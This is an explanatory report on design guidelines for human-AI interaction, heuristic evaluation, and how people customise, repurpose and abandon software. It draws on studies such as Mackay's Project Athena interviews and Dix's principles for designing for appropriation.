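# Guidelines for human-AI interaction, and customisation and appropriation as measures of AI tools

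## What design guidelines, customisation and appropriation are

Design guidelines for human-AI interaction are short published rules for how an AI system should behave towards the people who use it. A typical one, "Support efficient correction", means that users should be able to correct the system's mistakes easily. Designers use the guidelines to choose between alternatives, and reviewers use them to look for faults in a product. Microsoft published a list of 18 in 2019, and researchers have since written others for chatbots and for AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

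Lists of this kind are much older than AI products. By 1990, collections of rules for user interfaces had about a thousand entries, which put developers off. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) used nine instead, including "provide feedback" and "provide clearly marked exits".

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, also judge a tool by what people do with it once they have had it for a while. Those who watched people at work kept finding them using software in ways its designers had not planned, and many came to see this as a merit of the software. In *Designing for Appropriation*, Dix (2007) took such improvisation as evidence that users understand a tool and are comfortable enough with it to make it their own. Dix allowed exceptions such as the espresso machine, which does one thing very well and which people have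 little reason to want more from.

### People who email links to themselves

The ways people save web pages illustrate these terms. *Keeping Found Things Found on the Web* (Jones, Bruce and Dumais, 2001) observed how people kept track of web pages they wanted to see again. Browsers already had bookmarks and a history list, but the participants made little use of either. Several emailed themselves the address with a comment. Others printed the page, saved it to the hard drive, or pasted the address into a document or a personal web site. The paper explains these choices by what each method did for the person. For most participants, a bookmark didn't work as a reminder or record why the page mattered and what to do about it. A self-addressed email could do both, because it arrived in an inbox they checked anyway and had room for a note.

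Writing to other people is an *intended use* of email, one its designers planned for and could have listed before release. Mailing a link to oneself is an *unforeseen use*, one outside that list. Unforeseen uses may be helpful, neutral or harmful. Mailing oneself a link is also a *workaround*, an unforeseen use that makes up for something a tool does badly or lacks. In this case the gap is in the browser, so somebody who studied only the mail program would see the habit but miss the reason for it. Not every unforeseen use is a workaround. For example, a person who keeps a diary by mailing home a paragraph each night may not be making up for anything.

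Suppose the self-emailer now sets up a filter that moves every message they send themselves into a folder named "To read". This is *customisation*, a deliberate change a user makes to a tool's settings, instructions or parts that lasts beyond one session. If the mail program instead records which messages the user opens and starts ranking the self-addressed ones at the top, that is *personalisation*, a change the system makes to itself by learning from the user's behaviour. *Appropriation* is the whole process by which people fit a tool into their own practice, whether they customise it or use it for new purposes.

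The distinction between customisation and appropriation comes from Dourish's *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, a paper centred on an experimental document system called Placeless Documents. Customisation in the traditional sense is "the explicit reconfiguration of the technology in order to suit local needs". Appropriation can include that, but it can also mean using an unchanged tool for something it was not designed to do. Someone who emails themselves but never writes a filter has appropriated the mail program without changing it. The distinction matters for measurement because a customisation leaves a trace that an evaluator can count, such as a changed setting or a saved instruction. When someone uses an unchanged tool for a new purpose, any trace is in the content of what they did.

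### Where the terms blur

Writers do not use these words consistently. Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, in *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems*, found no standard terminology even for customisation. One older division separates surface customisation, where users pick from options the designers prepared, from deep customisation, where they add new behaviour to the system. It is also unclear how much of the work users must do themselves to count as customising. Haraty and colleagues cite a figure that 85% of Firefox users had installed add-ons, and most people who extend software this way rely on parts that somebody else made. Under the definition above they are all customising, because they chose the change and it lasts. Far fewer would count if customising required building something.

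Customisation and personalisation differ mainly in who starts the change. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) write about robots, but their scheme also applies to software. The user initiates customisation by making explicit choices, while the system initiates personalisation by building and updating a model of one individual. They place adaptation between the two, as when a robot lowers its voice in a quiet room or raises it in a noisy one without any model of the person in front of it. They treat the terms as regions on a continuum because a single product often does all three at once. They also note that customisation takes effort, which puts people who lack the time, skill or confidence to change settings at a disadvantage.

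Chatbots combine customisation and personalisation. *Offscript* (2025), a study of whether models follow users' standing instructions, describes four mechanisms that the leading providers offered in late 2025: custom instructions, chat history, preset styles, and personal details such as a name or occupation. It calls all four "personalization". By the definitions used here, a user who writes instructions, picks a style or fills in personal details is customising, while a model that uses old conversations to shape new answers is personalising. Memory can involve both, because a user who edits what a chatbot remembers is customising the material it uses to personalise. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports that users of AI companions want to decide which past conversations the system keeps, which it deletes and which it leaves out of later exchanges.

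Language models also make it hard to tell asking from configuring. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) argues that reconfiguration is a regular part of interacting with a language model, whereas in earlier software it was left to occasional acts of appropriation. A user who types "answer in one paragraph" has reconfigured the tool for a single reply. If that counted as customisation, nearly every prompt would, and the measure would be useless, so a change must outlast the session to count.

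Intended use is also harder to define for an assistant that will attempt almost any request. The designers of a mail program could quickly list its uses, but the designers of such an assistant must either omit most uses or write entries as broad as "help with writing", which cover almost anything. The broader the entries, the fewer uses can count as unforeseen, whatever people do with the assistant.

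In domestication theory, an account of how technologies enter daily life, "appropriation" means only acquiring a technology. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes three phases that follow: giving the technology a place, working it into routines, and letting its use become part of how one appears to others. This report uses Dourish's broader sense of "appropriation", which includes much of this process.

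### Inspections, benchmarks and studies of use

The usual way to check a product against guidelines is *heuristic evaluation*, an inspection in which a few evaluators compare the product with a list of guidelines without testing it on users. ("Heuristic" is the field's older word for a guideline of this sort.) Calvin University's *Heuristic Evaluation*, a set of course notes, likens it to reading through code for bugs. The procedure is simple, and the teaching materials by DePaul University, *Heuristic Evaluation*, and by Kocejko, in *Steps for a Heuristic Evaluation*, agree on most of it:

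1. Somebody gathers three or four evaluators and settles who the users are and in what setting they will use the product.
2. Each evaluator works through the product alone, screen by screen or guideline by guideline, and notes every problem, where it occurs and which guideline it breaks.
3. The group merges the separate notes into one list.
4. Each evaluator rates the severity of every problem, and the group averages the ratings. The common scale runs from 0, not a problem at all, to 4, a catastrophe that the makers must fix before release.

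Evaluations use several people because one person misses many of the problems. Nielsen and Molich ran four experiments with evaluators who were not usability experts. In one, 37 computer science students studied printed screens from a Danish information service with 52 known problems. In another, 77 readers of a computer magazine sent in critiques of a one-page design. In the other two, 34 students tried telephone systems that customers operated by pressing keys. On average, one evaluator found between 20% and 51% of the known problems, depending on the system. People who did poorly overall sometimes caught a hard problem that better evaluators had missed, so pooling their reports helped a great deal. Nielsen and Molich calculated that five people would generally find about two thirds of the problems and that the gains would tail off at around ten. They advised evaluators to work independently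 at first so that they wouldn't steer one another towards the same problems.

In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) found that usability specialists were better at finding usability problems than non-specialists, and that specialists who also knew the particular kind of interface were better still. He also found that guidelines about exits and user errors were the hardest to apply, so a rule like "support efficient correction" may be hard to apply too.

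Evaluators have used the method on AI products with few changes. For *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), three evaluators checked nine AI agents, including Claude Code and Character.ai, against 14 principles, taking about an hour and a half per agent. They began each inspection as first-time users and decided whether each principle applied to the agent before judging how well the agent met it. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), eBay staff who design or advise on AI features rated products against 11 heuristics. Each person rated three products from a pool of four eBay features and eight outside products.

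Language models can also inspect interfaces for usability problems. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model receives a screen recording and a task, applies ten heuristics one at a time, then merges duplicate findings and ranks the rest by severity. Early results, from models that are now old, were mixed. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, by Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of the usability issues in two apps, while five experienced human evaluators together found 57% and 63%. But in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), the model found only 21.2% of the issues that human experts had identified, along with 27 that they had not. The results probably depend heavily on whose list of problems counts as complete. GPT-4o did particularly poorly on heuristics about flexibility and control, which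 are the ones closest to customisation.

Researchers score evaluators by matching their findings against a master list of known problems. This resembles a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. A benchmark for the mail program might consist of 200 old messages to retrieve, with a count of how many the search function returns. Anyone can run it again next month, or on a rival product, and compare the numbers without needing users or evaluators' opinions. But a benchmark can only include tasks its designers thought of, so this one would cover people writing to themselves only if its designers had thought of that use.

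In a *study of use over time*, researchers give people a tool and observe how they use it over weeks or months. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, argue that AI tools need such studies because people learn, customise and repurpose them as they use them. Only a longer study shows whether early enthusiasm lasts, and whether people make the tool part of their daily work or stop using it. Their paper is a workshop proposal and reports no trial of the method. They acknowledge that participants leave, software breaks, and researchers have to choose what to measure before they know what will happen. The makers of an AI tool may also update it during the study, so participants may be using a different product in the third month from the one they got used to in the first.

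### Why unforeseen use is hard to read

The two ways of judging a tool therefore apply at different times. Three people with a list of guidelines can check a product on the day it ships, or earlier, from drawings. Appropriation shows only after people have used the tool for a while, because habits such as emailing oneself don't form during an inspection of an hour and a half.

Giving evaluators more time would not fix this, because the inspection depends on what they can imagine. Nielsen and Molich counted a feature as a problem if it could be expected to bother some users during some "reasonable use", and an evaluator's idea of reasonable use will lean towards the uses the designers had in mind. They acknowledged that the evaluators' current mindset biases the method. Adding a list of unforeseen uses to the guidelines would not help either, because any use on the list has already been foreseen.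 Dix's answer was that designers can at least leave room for unexpected uses. An inspector can check for that room, but the check doesn't show whether anyone will use it or for what.

Waiting to see how people appropriate a tool and counting the cases gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a third of the messages in a mail program are ones people sent to themselves. The program may carry text and links flexibly enough that people trust it with jobs it wasn't designed for. Or the tools around it may fit badly, and people put up with email because bookmarks don't remind them of anything. Or some of the senders may be office staff mailing customer records to private accounts to get round a security rule. All three could be true at once, of different people or of the same person on different days. Dix gives an older example of the last kind. Before mobile phones were common, people rang home from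 a payphone, let it ring twice and hung up, as a free signal that they were ready for a lift. The callers and the phone company would have judged this use differently, because it avoided the charge for a call.

Knowing the cause does not always settle what to do either. In *How Do People Get Back to Information on the Web?*, Jones, Bruce and Dumais (2003) treated the emailed links as a sign of a gap and built a better bookmark that included reminders and context, but the results were mixed. In their follow-up, *Keeping and Re-Finding Information On the Web* (Bruce, Jones and Dumais, 2004), they still found no single method that gave people every function they wanted.

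WhatsApp turned a similar habit into a feature. People who wanted to leave themselves notes had to open a group chat and include themselves in it, as PhoneArena described in *You can now send yourself a message and undo an accidental deletion*. In November 2022 the company announced a "Message Yourself" feature for reminders, lists and photos, which Android Central covered in *WhatsApp's new feature allows you to "Message yourself"* (2022). Writing to oneself then became an intended use, so a count of unforeseen uses would have fallen even though people were still sending themselves notes much as before.

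## Why users customised their software at MIT's Project Athena

Researchers can count changed settings from users' files, but the files rarely show why users made the changes. In early 1990 Wendy Mackay, then a doctoral student at MIT, collected customisation files from 51 people over four months and asked them for their reasons. She reported their answers in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991).

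All 51 worked for Project Athena, a $100 million experiment in educational computing at MIT, sponsored by the computer makers Digital and IBM. The staff ran a campus-wide network of about 1,100 Unix workstations. Ten were managers, five were secretaries, 20 were programmers, and the other 16 did jobs such as training, documentation and operations. Staff could choose their own text editor and window manager (the program that controls how windows look and move), change fonts, colours, keys, mouse buttons and the screen layout, and define aliases (short names for long commands). In her thesis, *Users and Customizable Software* (Mackay, 1990), Mackay counted only changes that lasted from one session to the next, so changing a spreadsheet's default column width was customisation but resetting a column each time was not.

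Mackay combined three kinds of data. Questionnaires covered each person's background, the programs they used and how much they customised them. The workstations automatically produced records, including lists of customisation files and the dates they were changed. Mackay also spent about an hour with each person in their office, going through the files and asking about incidents from the previous week, because people soon forget such small decisions. During the four months, a reorganisation affected more than 80% of the staff, about half of them changed offices, and a major software upgrade arrived, so she probably saw more customisation than she would have in a quiet period.

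### How people decided

In Mackay's account, people first decide whether to try a new program and then whether to adopt it. After that they mostly use it without changing it. Occasionally something such as a new job, a colleague's suggestion, an upgrade or a free evening makes them think about how they work, and they decide whether to customise. They can change their own habits instead. One manager had noticed people writing themselves cheat sheets, and described this as customising themselves instead of the software.

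Mackay used herself as an example. Three or four times an hour, while writing, she hit some unknown combination of keys that put her text editor into "novice mode". A single command got her out, so she put off fixing the cause. When she finally tried, because she was writing a chapter on the subject, she couldn't find the combination in the manual, and her attempts left only half the editor's window working. She had expected the job to take an hour or two, and she gave up without finishing it. Anyone deciding whether to customise has to weigh a later benefit against time and effort that they can't estimate well.

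The staff named 31 different triggers and 20 different barriers. These were the most common:

| Trigger | Share of staff | Barrier | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing their own repeated patterns | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| Restoring old behaviour after a system change | 43% | Too hard to modify | 33% |
| Growing annoyance | 41% | An upgrade had broken things | 12% |
| Seeing a colleague's idea | 39% | Lack of interest | 12% |
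| Something breaking | 29% | Poor documentation | 10% |
| Learning a new system | 25% | The problem wasn't painful enough | 10% |

Mackay didn't give people a list of reasons to choose from, so the figures count only those who thought to mention a reason, and the true shares are probably higher. Only 6% gave higher productivity as a reason in itself, and 2% said a manager had suggested a change. "Lack of time" often meant that people weren't willing to risk an unknown amount of it. In Mackay's example, a woman has a report due at 5 pm and could save 20 minutes by automating a step. She gains nothing by finishing at 4:30, and if the automation goes wrong she may have no report at all. Mackay concluded that users "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough rather than look for the best arrangement.

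### Customising to keep the software the same

Restoring the software's old behaviour was one of the two most common triggers for customising, so it is harder to treat customisation as a sign that a tool has succeeded. Shortly before or during the study, a regular software release replaced Athena's standard window manager. Forty of the 51 people had been using an older one, and 31 of those 40 had customised it. Mackay found that all 31 kept working much as before. Twenty switched to the new program and altered it to behave like the old one, five did the same with a third program that was still in testing, and six refused to switch. The nine who had never customised the old window manager all learned the new one.

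One man said of the new window manager, "I hunt it down and kill it with extreme prejudice", and sent his group instructions for going back to the old one. Someone who only counted customisations after the release would have found 20 people adapting the new program and might have concluded that it suited them.

It is less clear why the other nine accepted the change. In her thesis, Mackay reports that three didn't know how to customise, five preferred on principle to use whatever was standard, and one thought learning the new program was easier. In *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (Mackay, 1990), published a few months later, she writes that seven non-technical staff didn't know they could go back. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, some people learned the new software only because they didn't know they had a choice.

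Mackay thought that making new software imitate old software would harm productivity in the long run. She didn't measure productivity, so this is a conjecture, though some of her interviews support it. One woman had used the same borrowed key combinations for about four years and said she went "crazy" at anyone else's workstation. The study also doesn't show that customising makes people resist change, because those who cared most about how their windows behaved may have been more likely to customise them.

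Mackay called the relationship between people and software *co-adaptive* because people adapt to the software and also adapt it to their own purposes, and each process affects the other over time. For example, the makers of Athena's message program, Zephyr, meant it for system announcements, such as a file server going down. Students who couldn't use the official online help service late at night set up a Zephyr list where anyone logged in could answer questions. The help service's staff began answering there too, because it reduced their own load, and later versions of Zephyr had features that supported this kind of use. One programmer used only Zephyr's customisation features to turn it into an alarm clock that sent him 500 beeping messages in a row. Customisation at Athena therefore included inventions as well as attempts to bring back the old software.

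### Borrowed files and Xerox's Buttons

Everyone in the study had borrowed at least some of their customisation files from colleagues. Mackay traced who lent files to whom and found that people borrowed from an average of 2.3 others. Secretaries borrowed from an average of 3.2 people and lent to 0.6. Most borrowing happened when people joined, which was when they knew least about what they would need. As a result, 78% of the staff used the same basic screen layout, although they could have changed almost all of it.

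Two groups shared most of the customisation files. Skilled programmers tried new software first, then announced their files or left them open for anyone to copy. Several liked this because they didn't have to talk to the people who took the files. Most other staff found these files too complicated. The second group, whom Mackay called *translators*, were usually less technical. They asked colleagues what they needed and made simpler files for them. About a fifth of the staff did this, and most work groups had one translator, who had simply taken on the job.

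Translators also spread mistakes. One man set up new secretaries' workstations from his own files and left his username in one of them, so whenever a secretary used a certain feature, a message went to him instead of her. The secretaries' manager told them to stop taking his files, but didn't tell him. Few managers knew staff were exchanging files, and none knew how much. One manager had marked a translator down because helping others took time from her main job.

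At EuroPARC, Xerox's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, researchers deliberately encouraged sharing. Dourish (1999), in *Evolution in the Adoption and Use of Collaborative Technologies*, describes their Buttons project. A button was an on-screen object that ran code when someone pressed it. People could keep buttons on their desktops, put them in documents or email them to each other. Early buttons contained only code in the programming language Lisp. Later versions let people change a button's appearance and set its parameters separately, so people who couldn't program could adapt it too. Heavy users had as many as fifty buttons on their screens.

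The project's researchers, MacLean and colleagues, also tried to build a "tailoring culture". They established that a button received by email belonged to the recipient, who was free to change it. This leaves the sender with less responsibility for the copy. *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) recounts that they also gave novices sample tools made by expert colleagues. Athena's staff had no such understanding about ownership, and one translator there joked that once you give someone your files, "you're responsible to them for life".

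Dourish judged that this culture mattered as much as the software, and Dix later advised designers to encourage sharing. Dourish worked at the laboratory, so this is an insider's judgement, and he doesn't compare Buttons with a group that had the software but not the culture. But his judgement fits what happened at Athena, where most people's customisations depended on a helpful colleague.

### An experiment with triggers and barriers

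Interviews reveal only the reasons that people remember and are willing to give. In *Triggering Triggers and Burying Barriers to Customizing Software* (2012), Banovic, Chevalier and colleagues tried to produce some of Mackay's triggers in a laboratory to see whether people customised more.

They asked 64 people to copy grids of coloured shapes, which took 720 commands such as choosing a fill colour or a border. Participants could pick each command from a menu, which took about 3.2 seconds, or from a palette, which took about 1.4. The palette lacked some of the commands they needed, and they had to add these one at a time through a dialogue box. Everyone received the same payment however long they took, so they had a reason to work faster. There were four groups of 16:

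- The control group saw only a general message between grids that they could customise the palette.
- The exposure group also practised customising one command during the warm-up and then using it from the palette.
- The awareness group received messages suggesting a particular command to add.
- Members of the social group each came with a friend. Their messages suggested a command and said that the friend had customised it and was working faster, whether or not this was true.

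Eight people in the control group customised, compared with 13 in the exposure group, 13 in the awareness group and 12 in the social group. With groups this small, the difference was not statistically significant. The prompts did significantly affect when people customised. The exposure group started earliest, partly because they had practised before the first grid, while the messages came only after it.

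People who customised finished in about 39 minutes on average, and the others took 49. The palette was faster, but participants chose whether to customise, so some of the gap may be because quicker or more confident people were more likely to do it.

Banovic and colleagues also included a command, a picture of a lemon, that participants needed only twice in the whole study, too rarely to be worth adding to the palette. During the middle third of the session, four of the 16 people in the exposure group added it anyway, compared with one in the social group and none in the other two groups. The researchers suggest that some people were repeating the action they had practised. The numbers are very small, but they are some evidence that a prompt could raise a count of customisations without helping anyone.

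The pilot studies may be more informative than the main result. When customising gave people keyboard shortcuts that they had to remember, they consistently chose not to do it. When it gave them a visible palette and the task was easy, everyone did it. The researchers then made the task harder until some people customised and others didn't. The rate of customisation therefore depended heavily on how they set up the task, and a difference in rates between two real products could have a similar cause. The experiment also couldn't test one of the two most common triggers at Athena, because no participant had existing habits in this software to preserve.

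### What a count of customisations can show

Page and colleagues counted customisations in ordinary use. They posted disks to 101 users of the word processor WordPerfect, didn't tell them the study was about customisation, and copied their settings after 28 days. Of these users, 92% had changed something, with an average of 9.1 changes each, and people who used the program more had customised it more. Page and colleagues took this as evidence against Mackay's account of users as too busy to customise.

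The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Banovic and colleagues cite Mackay as showing that most users don't customise, but Mackay found that 78% of the Athena staff had customised something, though only 11% had done so thoroughly. Busy people can still make changes that take little effort. In WordPerfect, 77% of users had altered the row of buttons, which was easy to edit, and only 4% had altered the menus. The count also included changes as small as the number of minutes between automatic backups.

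A count of customisations shows that people found a way to change the tool, managed to use it and thought it worth the trouble. If the changes are dated, a burst just after an upgrade probably means that people are undoing what the upgrade changed. Counting additions and removals separately also helps, because a combined figure would mix people who wanted more from the program with people who were removing what they didn't want. Among the WordPerfect users, 55% had added buttons for new features and 44% had removed buttons that came with the program. Page and colleagues read the removals as a sign that the designers could have chosen better defaults.

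A high count of customisations can include many that nobody uses. Mackay found that 32 of the Athena staff had aliases, but only 11 still used at least 80% of theirs, and one programmer used six out of 30. The instruction files that people now write for coding agents could fill up with old entries in the same way. In an earlier study of a program that sorted email, Mackay met a man who had copied all of a colleague's almost 100 rules. He would have ranked among the heaviest customisers in the laboratory that day, but he soon found that the rules didn't suit him and stopped using the program for many months.

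Low counts of customisations are just as hard to interpret. Athena's most senior systems programmers customised very little, because they had seen many systems come and go and didn't want to keep repairing their settings. A secretary who didn't know what a window manager was also customised very little. Other people tried something they had seen on a colleague's screen and deleted it before anyone recorded it. Mackay could tell these cases apart because she had interviewed people in their offices about their files.

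## Placeless Documents, onCue and the case for unforeseen use

Athena's staff mostly customised things the software's makers had already made adjustable. In 2003 Dourish asked what software needs for people to fit it into their work in ways its designers haven't provided for. Other researchers had mostly explained appropriation by looking at groups and organisations. Dourish argued that the way programmers build software matters too, using the document system Placeless Documents as his example.

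### Filing documents without folders

Dourish and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built Placeless Documents as an alternative to folders. A folder system makes people decide where a document belongs before they know how they will use it, and it assumes that each document belongs in one place. Dourish gave the example of his own paper, which he might file under papers, then work in progress, then a particular journal. Each folder records a fact about the paper, but anyone looking for it has to know which fact comes first.

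In Placeless, facts like these became *properties*, labels that people could attach to a document at any time and in any number. A document could be labelled as a draft, from Keith, about Placeless and due on 12 August, and people could group it with other documents by any of these properties. The system didn't require any particular properties, so people could make up their own.

An *active property* also contained code that ran when somebody used the document. For example, it could record each time someone opened the file, translate the text into French or keep a copy on a laptop up to date.

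Properties could be universal, applying to everyone, or personal to one user. Dourish's example is a purchase order for a computer. The person who asked for the computer sees a new machine, the manager sees a cost to the budget, and the technical staff see something to install. With personal properties, each could file the same document in their own way.

The developers used Placeless every day for about two years, and for part of that time it handled email for a group of about ten. They also built two prototypes on it, each based on other researchers' observations of a workplace.

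Macadam was for engineers planning a bridge, who had to file every letter, permit and drawing under their organisation's official categories. One engineer avoided a category that was too vague to find anything in later and filed the document under another, while admitting that it didn't belong there. Work groups wrote their own amendments on printed copies of the official list. This helped each group, but it could make documents harder for outsiders to find. Macadam therefore stored a group's changes as a layer on top of the official categories. The group could rename or move categories, and an outsider could switch that layer off to see the same documents in the official scheme.

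The other prototype, Bernoulli, moved documents through the steps of an office procedure. A study of a British building society had found that staff judged a mortgage application partly by where its information came from, so a salary figure from an employer counted differently from the same figure from the applicant. The official procedure didn't record the source, so staff walked between desks and made phone calls to find out. Bernoulli let people attach the sources to the document at each step.

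Dourish drew three design principles from this work:

- Support several views of the same information. Macadam could do this because it kept the documents separate from the categories that organised them.
- Make the consequences of actions visible. The team learned this partly from a fault in Placeless. Active properties added their own code to ordinary actions such as opening a document, so people found it harder to tell what an action would set off.
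- Let each application control how people share information, instead of fixing this in the underlying system. The team had built the division between universal and personal properties into Placeless itself. When they made applications for particular groups, they found that the right way to share depended on the task.

Properties also worked better for storage than for display. The team's email program stored each message's state as properties but showed people the usual folders and flags.

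The paper would be a weak evaluation of Placeless, though Dourish didn't present it as one. The daily users were mainly the developers, who understood the system and could change it. The paper explains how the prototypes would help mortgage staff and bridge engineers, but it doesn't describe either group using them. It is more useful as an account of the obstacles to appropriation, since the developers ran into some of them.

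Dourish called appropriation critical to the success of a technology once people have it. That makes appropriation a condition of success, which is a weaker claim than saying that any particular unforeseen use shows a tool has succeeded.

### Improvisation as a sign of success

In 2007, Dix made the stronger claim that people's improvisations with a tool are evidence that they have made it their own. Salovaara and Tamminen, in *Acceptance or appropriation?*, add that when a tool gains new purposes, it also gains users and settings that its designers weren't aiming for. They regard creative use as a sign of successful design in many cases, but not all.

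Dix gives three reasons to value appropriation. First, it lets a tool fit the situation. Designers can't study every place where people will use a word processor, and people need different things from it in an office, at home or on a laptop on a train. Second, needs change. Even a system that suited a work group perfectly would fit less well as new people joined or the business changed direction. Third, appropriation gives people a sense of ownership. Those who find their own way of using a tool feel in control of it and often show it off proudly. Dix offers this last reason as an observation and doesn't measure it.

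He also recognises that people sometimes appropriate a tool to get around its rules. A salesman might enter a "phantom order" to hold stock for a loyal customer, then cancel it later. This breaks the ordering system's rules, but it may help the company make the best sales overall. It may also leave another customer without the goods.

Salovaara and Tamminen describe a milder case, from interviews with 18 users of a program for coaching teams. Some valued the program because it helped them in arguments with managers. They could say that by introducing it, the managers had agreed to reorganise the work. If a questionnaire had asked these users whether the program was effective, they might have agreed for a reason the questionnaire's writers had not considered.

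Dix's evidence that designers can plan for improvisation is that some designs clearly prevent it. He proposes seven principles for making it easier:

- "Allow interpretation" means leaving some elements without a fixed meaning. On a Mac, people can colour a file red, and they decide whether red means urgent or faulty.
- "Provide visibility" means showing how the system works, including details that seem irrelevant to the task. The signal bars on a mobile phone let people walk around until they find better reception.
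- "Expose intentions" means telling users what a rule is for. Suppose logging in is slow, so one person in an office logs in each morning and everybody shares the session. If the login is there for security, this may be fine as long as someone is always at the machine. If it loads each person's own settings, sharing defeats the purpose. People who know the reason can break the rule without doing damage.
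- "Support not control" means giving people the functions they need for a task without forcing them through fixed steps. Designers can still add a step-by-step guide for common jobs, built from the same functions.
- "Plugability and configuration" means letting users connect parts in their own way. With Apple's Automator, someone could take a set of photographs, tint them sepia and email them to a group of friends in one sequence.
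- "Encourage sharing" means helping users pass on their discoveries, as Xerox did with Buttons. A program could have a "tips" button where people attach their favourite tricks to the functions they use.
- "Learn from appropriation" means redesigning the tool around what people have done with it. If people keep opening paint tins with a certain kind of screwdriver, a manufacturer can study that screwdriver and make a proper tin opener. Anthropic recently did something similar with Cowork, a product it built after seeing people use its coding agent for other work.

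Dix says most of these ideas were already in the literature, and he quotes an earlier book by Dourish for two of them. His contribution was to collect them in a form designers could use.

### onCue and the bookshop

Dix illustrates the principles with two systems from his own experience. One was onCue, a small palette that floated on the screen and was available during the dot-com years. When someone copied text, onCue guessed what kind of thing it was and offered services that could use it, such as a telephone directory for a person's name.

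In an interview, an enthusiastic early user said he sometimes wanted to look up a name or postcode that wasn't in any document. He would open an empty document, type the name, and copy it so that onCue would respond. He didn't consider this much of a problem and was rather proud of it. The designers hadn't foreseen this use, though Dix says it seemed obvious afterwards. In the next release, clicking the onCue icon opened a box where people could type.

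The second system handled orders for an online shop that sold books and other goods. The shop charged a customer's card only after the book administrator had checked that the books were in stock. A few months after launch, she asked for a way to mark orders as incomplete, partly so that the finance staff would notice them. The designers added a notes field and a choice of icons with no fixed meaning, such as stars and a question mark, rather than a single "incomplete" flag.

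At first the icons and notes served only the purpose she had described. An order might carry the note "book out of stock", for example. Later, out-of-stock orders had their own icon and the note gave the missing book's title, so the list of incomplete orders had become a list of books to reorder. Dix concludes that a design limited to the original request would have prevented this.

### Success or a missing feature?

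Derboven, Geerts and De Grooff write in *The Tactics of Everyday Practice* that researchers tend to describe unforeseen uses either as fascinating creativity or as the designer's failure to understand how people work. The onCue episode fits both descriptions. The user valued the tool enough to take several extra steps each time, but he needed those steps only because onCue had no place to type, and the designers agreed that this was worth fixing.

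The episode is therefore good evidence that onCue was useful to him, but not that it was well designed for what he was doing. It also shows little about flexibility, because he was looking up names and postcodes, which is what onCue was for, and only his way of starting the search was new. Derboven and colleagues give an example that suits Dix's argument better. People bought turntables to play records, but musicians began moving the records by hand to make rhythmic sounds. This "scratching" was a new purpose, and it would be odd to treat it as a sign that the turntable had been missing a feature. It later became an ordinary part of hip-hop.

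The bookshop is a stronger case than onCue because the open icons and notes gained a purpose that nobody had requested. But staff had left, so Dix had to infer what the new markings meant.

That turnover also suggests a drawback of leaving meanings open. A new administrator and the finance staff would both have to work out what each icon meant. Macadam let outsiders return to the official categories, but the shop had no official meanings for its icons. Dix doesn't say whether anyone was confused.

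Neither case can validate the principles. Dix calls simple after-the-fact evaluation of design principles "methodologically unsound", and he describes his own onCue example as an analysis after the fact. With hindsight, one can usually find some principle that a successful product followed. The designers of the shop system applied their principles in advance, but they had only one shop and no closed version to compare it with. Both examples also come from people who kept using the software, so they would leave out anyone who deleted onCue because its lack of a typing box irritated them.

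Dix presents the seven principles as prompts for reflection, "not a tick list to verify", and he limits where they apply. Very repetitive tasks may suit a design that leads people through each step. In safety-critical systems, people may have to operate the equipment exactly as its designers intended. Dix thinks explaining the reasons for the controls is especially important in such systems, because people bypass controls they don't understand. He mentions Chernobyl as an example. Salovaara and Tamminen make a similar exception for cash machines, which can be used in few other ways.

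These exceptions are sensible, but they make the main argument hard to refute. A design has succeeded if people improvise with the product, but a product that nobody improvises with may be one of the exceptions, like the espresso machine. Anyone measuring a product by its unforeseen uses therefore has to decide beforehand whether people ought to be able to repurpose it.

New uses may not be good ones. *Appropriating technology*, an essay on how people outside the centres of power use science and technology, argues that appropriated technologies have no inherent ethical advantage. Its examples include white supremacist groups, which have appropriated the internet.

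### People who stop using a tool

Appropriation can also end. Carroll, Howard and colleagues (2001), in *Identity, Power And Fragmentation in Cyberspace*, studied how Australians aged 16 to 22 used mobile phones and the internet. They held focus groups, collected diaries and accompanied six participants through parts of their days. They found three possible outcomes when people encounter a new technology. Some never take it up. Others try it, adapt it and make it part of their routines, which is appropriation. In *disappropriation*, people reject it, sometimes during the first trial and sometimes after long routine use.

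In *From Adoption to Use*, Carroll, Howard and colleagues (2003) observed this from the start by giving 30 young people new phones with free calls and internet access for a month. The phones used WAP, an early standard for opening specially made web pages. The participants first explored the phones in pairs, and most began customising them at once. One changed the on-screen greeting to "Sam rocks". Many were delighted, and a computing student asked whether he could buy his phone at the end.

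By the end of the month, many participants had given up on some of the phone's functions, and a few had rejected it completely. Internet use fell for almost everyone. Email was hard to type, and few websites had a WAP version. The phone also couldn't send text messages to other networks. Participants had expected to make free calls instead, but many ended up paying to text from their old phones and using the new one for calls.

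The same phone had a popular unforeseen use, "pranking". One participant rang an acquaintance and had an intimate conversation about relationships while three other people secretly listened on the speaker. Carroll and colleagues treat this as an example of users adapting a feature for their own leisure.

People therefore customised the product early and used it inventively even though many people were partly abandoning it. The study doesn't report whether the pranksters were among those who lost interest, so it can't show how inventive use and loss of interest were related for any one person. Use was also free, and cost mattered a great deal to this age group. Even so, the findings are a clear reason not to judge a product a success by counting new uses in the first week.

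Carroll (2004), in *Completing Design in Use*, turned these findings into a cycle in which users finish the design that professionals begin:

1. People judge a new tool by its features and by what they expect from it, and decide whether to adopt it.
2. They explore it in use, changing the tool and their own habits. Some reject it at this stage.
3. For those who continue, the tool settles into their routines, though they may still reject it later.
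4. Designers study how people now use the tool and work out what the next version needs.

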